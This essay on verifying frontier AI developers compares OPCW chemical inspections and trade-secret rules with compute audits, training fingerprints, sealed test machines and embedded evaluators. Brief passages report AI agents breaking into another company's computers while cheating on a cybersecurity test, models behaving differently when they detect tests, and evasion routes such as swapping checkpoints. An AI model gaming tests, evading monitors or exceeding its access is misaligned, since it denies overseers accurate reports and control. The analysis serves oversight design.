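According to OPCW figures, its inspectors spent an average of 18 inspector days (one inspector working for one day) on each Schedule 2 inspection in 2024, and just over eight on each inspection of a plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals (an OCPF). Since an OCPF inspection can last no more than 24 hours, a team of three would spend only about three of the eight inspector days at the plant. Travel, briefings and report writing probably account for most of the rest, so an inspection takes up much more of the inspectors' time than of the site's.

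In 2024 the OPCW inspected three OCPF sites that turned out not to be liable to inspection, because their declarations contained errors. These made up about 2 per cent of that year's OCPF inspections.

The OPCW has also reduced the burden on sites that contain plants in more than one class, as many large sites do. Under a method the Secretariat introduced in 2014, a mixed Schedule 3 or OCPF site that has been inspected in one class counts as already inspected when the computer selects sites in the other classes, so it should be selected less often.

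In their informal consultations on industry inspections in 2024, governments also discussed increasing the number of days' notice. More notice would give a company more time to find its records and decide what to cover, but it would also give a company with something to hide more time to clean its equipment.

In its account of that year, the OPCW does not list the loss of confidential information among the subjects that the chemical industry raised with it. Two international trade associations consulted the Secretariat regularly, and the sixteenth meeting of their joint coordination group covered market trends, cybersecurity, and chemical safety and security. However, the OPCW would have little reason to publicize complaints about its inspectors, and a trade association might raise a sensitive case in private.

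Some governments that host many inspections want more of them. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241 industry inspections a year, as India had done. If inspections had exposed their companies' valuable secrets, both governments would probably be more cautious. However, governments also benefit when other countries' plants are inspected, and companies pay most of the cost of hosting. A government's support for inspections, like a company's silence, is therefore weak evidence that the company is satisfied.

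### How many plants the inspectors reach

A system can keep secrets by looking at very little. The annual report for 2024 shows how unevenly inspections cover the industry.

| Class | Sites liable to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

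At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would need longer than the Convention has existed to inspect every Schedule 3 and OCPF site once. Schedule 2 sites are also inspected less often than the once every three to four years that British officials describe. The thiodiglycol plant might be inspected about twice a decade.

These rates also limit the share of plants that inspectors have seen in recent years. At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites were liable to inspection. Without any repeat visits, the 2,123 inspections from 2015 to 2025 would have covered 42 per cent of that number. The true share must be lower, because inspectors visit the 28 Schedule 1 sites and many Schedule 2 sites several times a decade. Counting inspections before 2015 would raise the share, but some of the plants visited then have probably closed.

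The low coverage has more to do with money and the number of plants than with secrecy. The OPCW performed 241 inspections a year until the pandemic and 200 in 2024, under much the same confidentiality rules. In its statement, Britain treated the number of inspections as a question of resources. The industry associations had asked for thinly spread inspections in 1991.

Low coverage protects secrets, since inspectors cannot steal a process from a plant they never visit. It also means that the record of confidentiality is based on few visits to any one company. Most OCPF managers have probably never seen the safeguards tested at their own plants.

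### Why inspectors take so few samples

The number of industry inspections that included sampling and analysis fell from 11 in each of 2015 and 2016 to ten in 2017, nine in 2018 and six in 2019. The pandemic then almost stopped sampling, with one such inspection in 2020, none in 2021 or 2022 and one in 2023. There were six in 2024. From 2015 to 2024, inspectors took samples in 55 of 1,923 industry inspections, or slightly less than 3 per cent.

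Confidentiality may help to explain why sampling was always rare, because companies fear that a sample will reveal a catalyst or an unannounced product. But it does not explain why sampling fell between 2015 and 2019, when the number of inspections did not change and the 2017 revision of the confidentiality policy left the main protections in place. Cost may explain part of the decline, since sampling needs extra inspectors, heavy instruments and laboratory space.

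By comparison, in 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections of a Syrian government research centre near Damascus, with access to every room and with sampling and analysis. In November 2018 inspectors detected a chemical from entry 2.B.04 of Schedule 2, a family of phosphorus compounds that includes precursors of nerve agents. Syrian officials could not explain it to the OPCW's satisfaction. The question was still unresolved six years later, after the eleventh round of inspections.

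The Syrian government was under suspicion, and the centre was not a commercial plant, so the result is not evidence of how many companies are cheating. It does show that sampling can add to a check of the centre's records, which would have found the chemical only if someone had written it down.

### What the inspections have found

None of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 led to an "uncertainty", the most serious finding. Eleven led to an "issue requiring further attention", the next most serious. After 108 of the 200 inspections, the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration.

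Inspections regularly lead to corrected declarations. The absence of uncertainties may mean that nearly all declared plants are obeying the treaty, which is likely, since most exist to make ordinary products. But the figures would look the same if a few plants were cheating in ways that a short visit with few samples does not reveal. A government with a secret weapons programme would also be more likely to put it somewhere it had not declared.

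Syria's history supports that last point. A special OPCW team examined Syria's declaration of its weapons programme. After the team's questions, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and activities involving six chemical warfare agents. Routine industry inspections are not designed to find such omissions.

The paperwork that supports routine inspections is also unreliable. Countries report their trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, so the exporter's figure for a shipment should match the importer's. Of 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in 2023, 567 (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. Many of these discrepancies may result from different ways of recording the same shipment, but having so many would make a diversion harder to notice. Confidentiality does not cause this problem, because the Secretariat can see both figures.

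### Whether secrecy weakened the checks

Confidentiality most clearly weakens verification on the technical side, because the restricted software that OPCW chemists complained about can hide an important unlisted chemical. Redaction also gives inspectors less context, although inspectors in the French trial of 1989 found the diversion anyway.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the results. The OPCW publishes the number of uncertainties but no account of the individual inspections. Governments receive a detailed Verification Implementation Report each year and can comment on it. The document number of the report for 2019 contains the letters HP, which apparently stand for Highly Protected. An independent chemist who wanted to know whether inspectors had asked the right questions at a certain kind of plant would therefore have to take the governments' word for it.

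The Douma dispute showed how damaging this can be when people stop trusting the OPCW. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* traces the problem to the treaty's design, because the negotiators assumed that the organisation's experts would be competent and would not need to explain how they reached their conclusions. That assumption became much harder to defend when social media users and hostile governments challenged the findings on Syria.

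Russia's representative to the OPCW alleged that the Secretariat had suppressed information and had kept almost all the experts who went to Douma from drafting the report. He also cited a letter from scientists and public figures, including the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, that called for urgent action to restore public trust (United Nations, 2020). Russia was Syria's ally and had its own reasons to discredit the investigation, but Bustani's support is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

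The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the two inspectors were "not whistle-blowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views (Daily Herald 2020). His account fits the investigators' finding that neither man had seen most of the evidence, since most of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. But the confidentiality rules that the men had broken also kept the OPCW from publishing all its evidence for other engineers to judge.

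An accused company could face the same difficulty. If inspectors recorded an uncertainty at the thiodiglycol plant and a rival government claimed that the plant was making mustard gas, the records that could clear it would include its customer list and process settings, so the company could not prove its innocence in public without revealing its secrets. Its government could show the evidence to other States Parties in confidence, but people who distrusted those governments could not check it.

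## What an AI developer would have to show and would want to protect

To make an advanced AI model, a company runs an enormous calculation, called training, on thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished weights are stored as a computer file. At one byte per number, a trillion weights would fill one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

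Stolen model weights are easier to use than a stolen copy of the thiodiglycol plant's reactor diagram, because a thief needs only computers to run the model but would have to build a reactor to use the diagram. Inspectors would seldom need a copy of the weights, but they would more often need to know how the company trained the model, which is also a valuable secret.

### What an inspector might check

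No treaty yet specifies what inspectors would look for at an AI company, so what a developer would have to show depends on which rules governments agree on. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered a limit on the computation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ of these operations. Under the paper's scheme, inspectors would interview a developer's staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code.

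Inspectors could start from the company's chips. Suppose an invented developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days at an average of 40 per cent of that speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the company declares one training run of 1 × 10²⁶ operations, it still has to account for the other 2.1 × 10²⁶, which it may have used for experiments or for answering customers' questions. Inspectors depend on records for this, because unused computing, unlike unused thiodiglycol, cannot be measured in a tank. The total also depends on the assumed speed of the chips. At 50 per cent, they would have performed 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, an increase nearly as large as the declared run.

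Inspectors can use electricity consumption as an outside check by converting it into a rough number of operations. Wasil and colleagues warned that such estimates may reveal only large violations.

Inspectors could also estimate the size of a run from the model itself. For a design that uses every weight at every step, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data would need:

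6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

This is close to the declared figure, but inspectors can do the calculation only if the company reveals the size of its model and of its training data, which competitors would like to know.

Inspectors would also need to know which model they were looking at. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and could submit a harmless one for testing while using another.

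Test results are harder to judge than quantities of computing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gave the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective test. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or disprove. An AI inspector may therefore have to work out what a company is claiming before checking it, whereas a chemical inspector can compare tonnes with a declaration. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on the tests simply because training taught it to.

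Inspectors would likely also cover security, and might ask who can copy the weights, whether the company monitors every use of its models, and how it responds to warning signs.

### Where the inspector's list meets the company's

| What the inspector checks | Useful evidence | What the company would reveal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing | Chip counts, activity logs, electricity records | Capacity, and the size and timing of new models | Moderate, because totals may be enough |
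| Identity of the model | A fingerprint of the weights | Very little if the weights stay in place | Small |
| Safety tests | Scores, failures, checkpoints | Abilities of unreleased models, launch plans | Moderate |
| Effect of training on behaviour | Training data, reward rules, records of changes | Training methods | Nearly complete |
| Behaviour in use | Transcripts | Customer records, staff research | Large, though staff can remove names |
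| Security | Access lists, monitoring rules, incident reports | Weak points an attacker could use | Large |

A model's weights are valuable, but an inspector can test the model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the company's computers. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector checking whether training rewarded deception has to see what it rewarded. Hiding the reward rules would prevent this check, just as hiding a chemical plant's delivery notes would prevent a mass balance.

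### Tests by government institutes and outside laboratories

Outsiders at first saw little beyond the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with independent laboratories on tests before release. The testers received early checkpoints of the o3 model and the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both need the companies' agreement to get this kind of access.

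A tester who can only send questions to a model learns little more about the company's methods than a customer does. This kind of testing puts few secrets at risk, but it also misses a lot. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

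### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how much computing they used for training, and to give it to the European Commission on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and developers of such models have further duties.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. If a company's documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including source code.

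Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must have effective cybersecurity measures, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The deletion rule is stricter than the OPCW's practice of keeping classified documents indefinitely. But the Act lets the Commission decide what is necessary, and a developer under investigation may disagree.

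Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces serious risks, and OpenAI wrote it to meet the European rules and a California law on AI transparency. An inspector can learn from such a document which procedures to look for, but would need access to internal records to find out whether staff follow them.

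### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In the White House accord of 29 September, leading AI companies made a broader promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders investigate and publish. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

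According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control in the negotiations over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. The company named computing and training information as commercially sensitive.

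OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, and cooling-off periods. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its team will examine whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls on them or on their successors, and that it insisted on the right to explain publicly what it could not check. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives further terms.

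| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it holds back for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
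| Redactions | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Evaluator's protection | No company veto over findings; may question redactions publicly | OpenAI may not hide information for being unfavourable; may explain how redactions affect conclusions |

Because Anthropic does not let METR see the model's architecture (the design of its network), METR may be unable to estimate the computing used in a training run from the model itself, and would then have to rely more on records of chip use.

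The OpenAI terms also let Apollo speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer described an unreported incident that Apollo could not establish independently, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise.

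Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff have a reason to be cautious in an interview.

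An evaluator that holds secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

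### A report with most of its best evidence removed

The evidence an evaluator needs can also be what a company most wants to protect, as it was when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That assessment began before the new access arrangement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models and estimates of their progress, and let METR interview its researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

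On 5 November 2026, METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

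Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would also show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. The second argument is serious because publishing a dangerous method could defeat the purpose of inspecting it. But it also suits a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction.

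The public version of a document can also give a different impression from the private one. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its estimate but conveyed more certainty than the private text.

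In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

Redactions mattered far less when METR studied a different subject, the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act without authorisation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator can describe a flaw in monitoring without explaining how to build a better model, but it is harder to explain why a company's research has sped up without revealing how other companies could do the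 same.

### Recording a fingerprint during training

Some technical methods could let an inspector check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash, so the hash can identify the file without revealing its contents.

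A check of a training run could go as follows:

1. Before training, the developer gives the inspector fingerprints of the starting weights, the training data and the training program.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hands over the fingerprint of each one. The files stay at the company.
3. Afterwards, the inspector picks some intervals at random.
4. On a secured computer at the company, staff load the checkpoint from the start of each chosen interval. The computer confirms its fingerprint and repeats that part of the training.
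5. The computer compares the result with the next checkpoint and tells the inspector only whether they match.

The company cannot change its account of the run later, because the inspector already has the fingerprints. Repeating a random sample of intervals is more likely to catch a large fraud than a small one. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 60 at random, using about 6 per cent of the original computing. If the company has lied about 50 intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 96 per cent. If it has lied about only five, the chance is about 27 per cent.

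Repeating the training exactly is difficult. Chips perform many additions in parallel and round the results, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Even if the company has been honest, the repeat might not match the recorded fingerprint. The computer would have to compare the weights and accept small differences, and a dishonest company could try to hide a change within the permitted margin.

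The fingerprints also give inspectors no information about a run the company never declared. Wasil and colleagues thought that to detect such a run, inspectors at data centres would probably need chips that keep activity logs.

Programmers use hashes routinely, but using them this way to inspect an advanced developer is still a proposal. Baker cited research by Yonadav Shavit suggesting that mechanisms on the chips could verify compliance with rules for large training runs while preserving privacy. Baker cautioned that these mechanisms needed further development, and that chip users might oppose verification for fear of exposing their data and software to spies.

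### Running the test on the company's machine

An inspector can also bring its own test questions and run them on the developer's model. The inspector has to keep the questions secret, because a company that knew them in advance could train its model to answer them. Running the test on a machine that neither side can secretly alter could protect both sides' secrets.

The company would provide a computer with a trusted virtual machine, a section whose memory other software cannot read. The company and the inspector would both examine the testing program before anyone loaded it. The processor would then produce a signed statement of which program was running, so the inspector could confirm that nobody had replaced it. The company would load the model's weights and the inspector would load the test questions, both encrypted. The machine would run the test, release the score and erase everything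 else.

The main protection is limiting how much information leaves the machine. If the test has 100 questions and the machine reports only pass or fail for each, the results contain at most 100 bits. A one-terabyte weights file contains 8 trillion bits, so the results could not contain the weights. They could still contain a short secret, such as one important training setting, if someone had written the testing program to look for it. Both sides therefore have to examine the program carefully.

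The basic tools exist. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced research on tools of this kind to protect its weights and its users' data. But Anthropic designed them for security, and using them to settle a dispute between a company and a suspicious inspector would be a further step. METR's staff already work at Anthropic on company hardware, but they rely more on agreed rules of access than on a machine that hides secrets from them.

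Running a test on a sealed machine does not ensure that the test is good. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect a test. The inspector would also have to confirm that the company had loaded the right model, for example by matching its weights to a fingerprint from training.

### Checking which model gave an answer

Even a successful test does not show that the company uses the same model for its customers. *TOPLOC* presents a way to check this, with software that records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations while it writes an answer. Someone else can later use the fingerprints to find out whether the provider changed the model or the prompt, using a fraction of the original computation. The checker has to repeat some of the work with the same model, however, so a company with secret weights would have to provide a secured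 copy.

With CommitLLM, the provider commits to a record of the calculation as it answers, and the customer checks the record on an ordinary processor. According to a summary by CCSD, at the University of Buenos Aires, this avoids both fingerprints that a provider can fool and proofs that are impractical for everyday use. The measurements used openly available models, including Qwen2.5-7B, so they do not establish that an inspector could run the same check on a company's secret weights.

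The strongest protection would come from a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer while keeping the weights secret. Researchers have done this for language models, but the proofs are slow to produce. One system, zkLLM, took about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per proof, and proving 100 test answers one after another would take about 80 days.

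Other methods calculate on encrypted data or split the work between several computers so that none sees all of it. They could hide the inspector's questions from the company without a sealed machine, but they also add significant overhead, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). An inspector could shorten the wait for proofs by requesting them for only five of the 100 answers, chosen at random after the test, but proving those five would still take about four days at the same rate.

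## Applying the chemical rules to an AI developer

Fingerprints, sealed machines and mathematical proofs could limit what an inspector learns about a model, but rules are still needed on who sends inspectors, who may refuse them, and who pays after a leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules, and several groups of researchers have proposed borrowing from it for a treaty on AI.

### Proposals that borrow from the OPCW

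In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament, held an event on arms control and AI. Afterwards Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the countries' own officials did the inspecting 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. The researchers therefore recommended a new international body that would deal with industry much as the OPCW does.

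The proposal's main method comes from the organisation that watches for nuclear tests through 337 monitoring facilities. A similar network for AI would track electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. Inspectors would visit if the data looked odd or a government asked, and would also make routine visits to the largest sites.

An unexplained surge in computing could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. The researchers wanted this because governments have not used challenge inspections against countries with a powerful ally. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives their argument some support. But a false alarm would send inspectors at short notice into a company that had done nothing wrong. The researchers left how to set the triggers for later work, and their short proposal has no rules on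 trade secrets.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulators limit computing power, as the chemical treaty restricts the ingredients of weapons, instead of trying to judge each finished model. Countries would declare their data centres, auditors would visit the major ones, and governments could request challenge inspections of sites they suspected of exceeding the limit. The group thought that the OPCW's combination of checks made weapons programmes hard to hide, but Syria's 20 amendments to its declaration are a reason for doubt.

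The most detailed use of the chemical rules is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put the United States and China in charge. Its challenge inspections are modelled on the chemical ones, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any country. Both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors.

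The AI draft's voting rule is much weaker than the chemical one. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Under the AI draft, every council member must agree to an inspection, and the first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

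The draft also weakens confidentiality. Inspectors could tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty, but the treaty's technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received. A French or British developer's secrets would therefore reach the governments of the two countries where its main rivals are based. Under the chemical rules, the Secretariat needs the consent of the government concerned before it can pass on an inspection report. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that verification might leak sensitive information, but thought the risk of human extinction was worse.

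### Researchers who prefer another model

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Training advanced AI needs expensive, visible buildings full of chips that inspectors can count. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Regulators could focus on the five to ten largest developers, and only countries that met the agency's standards could import the best chips.

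*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares nuclear, chemical and financial regulation and favours building governance in layers. Countries would start with domestic rules like those that require banks to check their customers. Agreements between pairs of countries would follow, and then a treaty with nuclear-style inspections. The chip-based tools the treaty would need could take six to eight years or more to develop and install.

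Nuclear inspections are a good model for counting chips, but a similar agency for AI would still have to enter private companies and would need rules to protect their secrets. The IAEA also has a duty to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The chemical rules are therefore worth testing whichever model governments choose.

Good confidentiality rules may not be enough to win over a government. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons, although negotiators had drafted a minimum-information rule much like the chemical one. In their case studies, Wasil and colleagues attributed the rejection to concern about proprietary information and a belief that the checks would not work, because a country could hide a weapons programme in sites it had no duty to declare. These objections are compatible, since a government has little reason to expose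 its companies' secrets to inspections that would miss cheating.

### Which rules carry over

The minimum-information rule also applies to AI, but the minimum depends on what the treaty limits. Checking a limit on computing could require very little information. Belfield described a check in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, without learning anything about their calculations. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

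Loopholes increase the minimum information that inspectors need. According to research that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews, a developer could train a large "teacher" model above the limit, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. To rule this out, inspectors would have to ask where the smaller model's training data came from, which the company may not want to reveal.

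The rule that lets companies nominate their own secrets needs more change to suit AI developers. Under the OPCW Confidentiality Annex, the host can point out items that it considers sensitive "and not related to the purpose of the inspection". That description fits the thiodiglycol plant's new dye ingredient, but often not an AI developer's training methods, which may be what the inspectors came to check. A developer might also nominate nearly everything, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report suggest.

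An AI treaty should therefore require a reason for each nomination and let someone outside the company reject it. Secrecy should also expire. The negotiators of the Annex wanted classification to ensure the "justified durability" of secrecy, in the words of the FAS copy, but OPCW classifications last indefinitely unless a government sets a limit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimated that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so two years would be a reasonable default for how long a training method stays secret.

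Keeping sensitive data on site suits AI even better than it suits chemistry, because inspectors can test a model without moving it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights at a few monitored locations, secured even against the developer's own staff, so that nobody can use the model unobserved. It also recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, so that close monitoring reveals fewer secrets. But the developer controls the computers that hold the evidence and could alter it. Sealed storage is enough to protect a paper diagram, but for a digital file inspectors also need a fingerprint recorded earlier, so they can check that the file hasn't changed.

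Governments should also keep the right to learn inspectors' names in advance and reject any inspector. Because there are so few developers, governments could consult the company about every name. Giving developers the 48 hours' warning that Schedule 2 sites receive would be riskier, because a developer can replace a file in minutes, while a chemical plant would struggle to remove tonnes of product and every trace of it in two days. Advance warning is safe only if the company has already handed over the fingerprints of its files and its activity records.

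Restricted analysis works for questions that inspectors can write down beforehand. AI inspectors could run a fixed test on a sealed machine and see only the score. But chemical inspectors have an agreed library to search, and nobody has compiled one of dangerous AI behaviour. Inspectors would also want to look further after a surprising score, just as OPCW chemists sometimes need the full analysis to explain a false positive.

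Mathematical proofs would not fully solve this problem, because existing proof systems for AI do not hide a model's architecture, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Anthropic does not show its models' architecture even to METR.

The OPCW's exemption from liability is the worst rule to copy unchanged. Losing a secret worth $480,000, as in the thiodiglycol example, is serious for a small plant, but an AI developer could lose thousands of times as much. Making the inspectorate liable would not work either, because a body like the OPCW, which has lacked money even for its own fences and alarms, could not pay a billion-dollar judgment. A treaty could keep the inspectorate exempt but require governments to compensate companies.

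### Objections to the comparison

An inspector can measure a plant's thiodiglycol in tonnes without learning how the plant makes it, but checking a model's reward rules means reading the same information the developer wants to keep secret. Andersson Sundén and colleagues made a related point by contrasting sarin, which has no civilian use, with chips that can train either medical models or cyberweapons. Thiodiglycol would be a fairer comparison, since it has both civilian and weapons uses and inspectors can still monitor it by checking quantities.

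A treaty could begin in the same way, with a limit on computing, which inspectors can check from chips and logs. But training methods improve, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year, and governments would eventually have to tighten it or inspect the methods. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer will let some outsiders see much of its training recipe under controlled conditions. However, METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic accepted, and the company might refuse the same access to an international team.

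A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model, and copying a one-terabyte file over a connection of one gigabit a second would take only about two and a quarter hours. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Inspectors never need to hold the weights, so the treaty can forbid them to connect any device to a machine that stores them. The file's size may also make unauthorised copying easier to notice.

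Inspections might even reduce the risk of theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest insiders. Inspectors who checked security could press companies to improve. But their notes on each company's weak points would be valuable to thieves, so the notes should stay at the site.

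Coded names would not conceal AI developers' identities. The OPCW can hide one plant among more than 5,000, but anyone in the industry would recognise a site with 100,000 chips from the number alone. An inspectorate would have to hide the figures by reporting only ranges, withholding them until a model's release, or telling other governments only whether a site met the limit.

Those governments might not trust a bare "yes", which is why chemical declarations go to every member that wants them. As a compromise, officials could read the figures on a screen at the inspectorate without taking copies. The OPCW's confidentiality policy allows this method when the OPCW releases information to another organisation. Having few developers also helps, because only a few people would know each secret and investigators could trace a leak more easily.

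Inspectors might come from a rival country or later join a rival company. The OPCW Annex forbids former staff to disclose secrets, but it does not stop them from working for a competitor. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, so they all have to look for another job. The temptation to join a competitor would be greater in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million.

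Better pay would help and would not cost much by the industry's standards. Raising 100 inspectors from $130,000 to $500,000 would cost $37 million a year. The same money would buy fewer than 1,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues gave, about $500,000 for 16. In return, inspectors could accept a two-year paid ban on working for any developer. By the end of the ban, most of what they had learned would be out of date.

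Inspectors' nationality is harder to deal with. If the United States and China each rejected the other's citizens, the inspectorate would lose many of the people best qualified to do the work. It could let inspectors of any nationality count chips and let only those from countries without a competing developer examine training methods.

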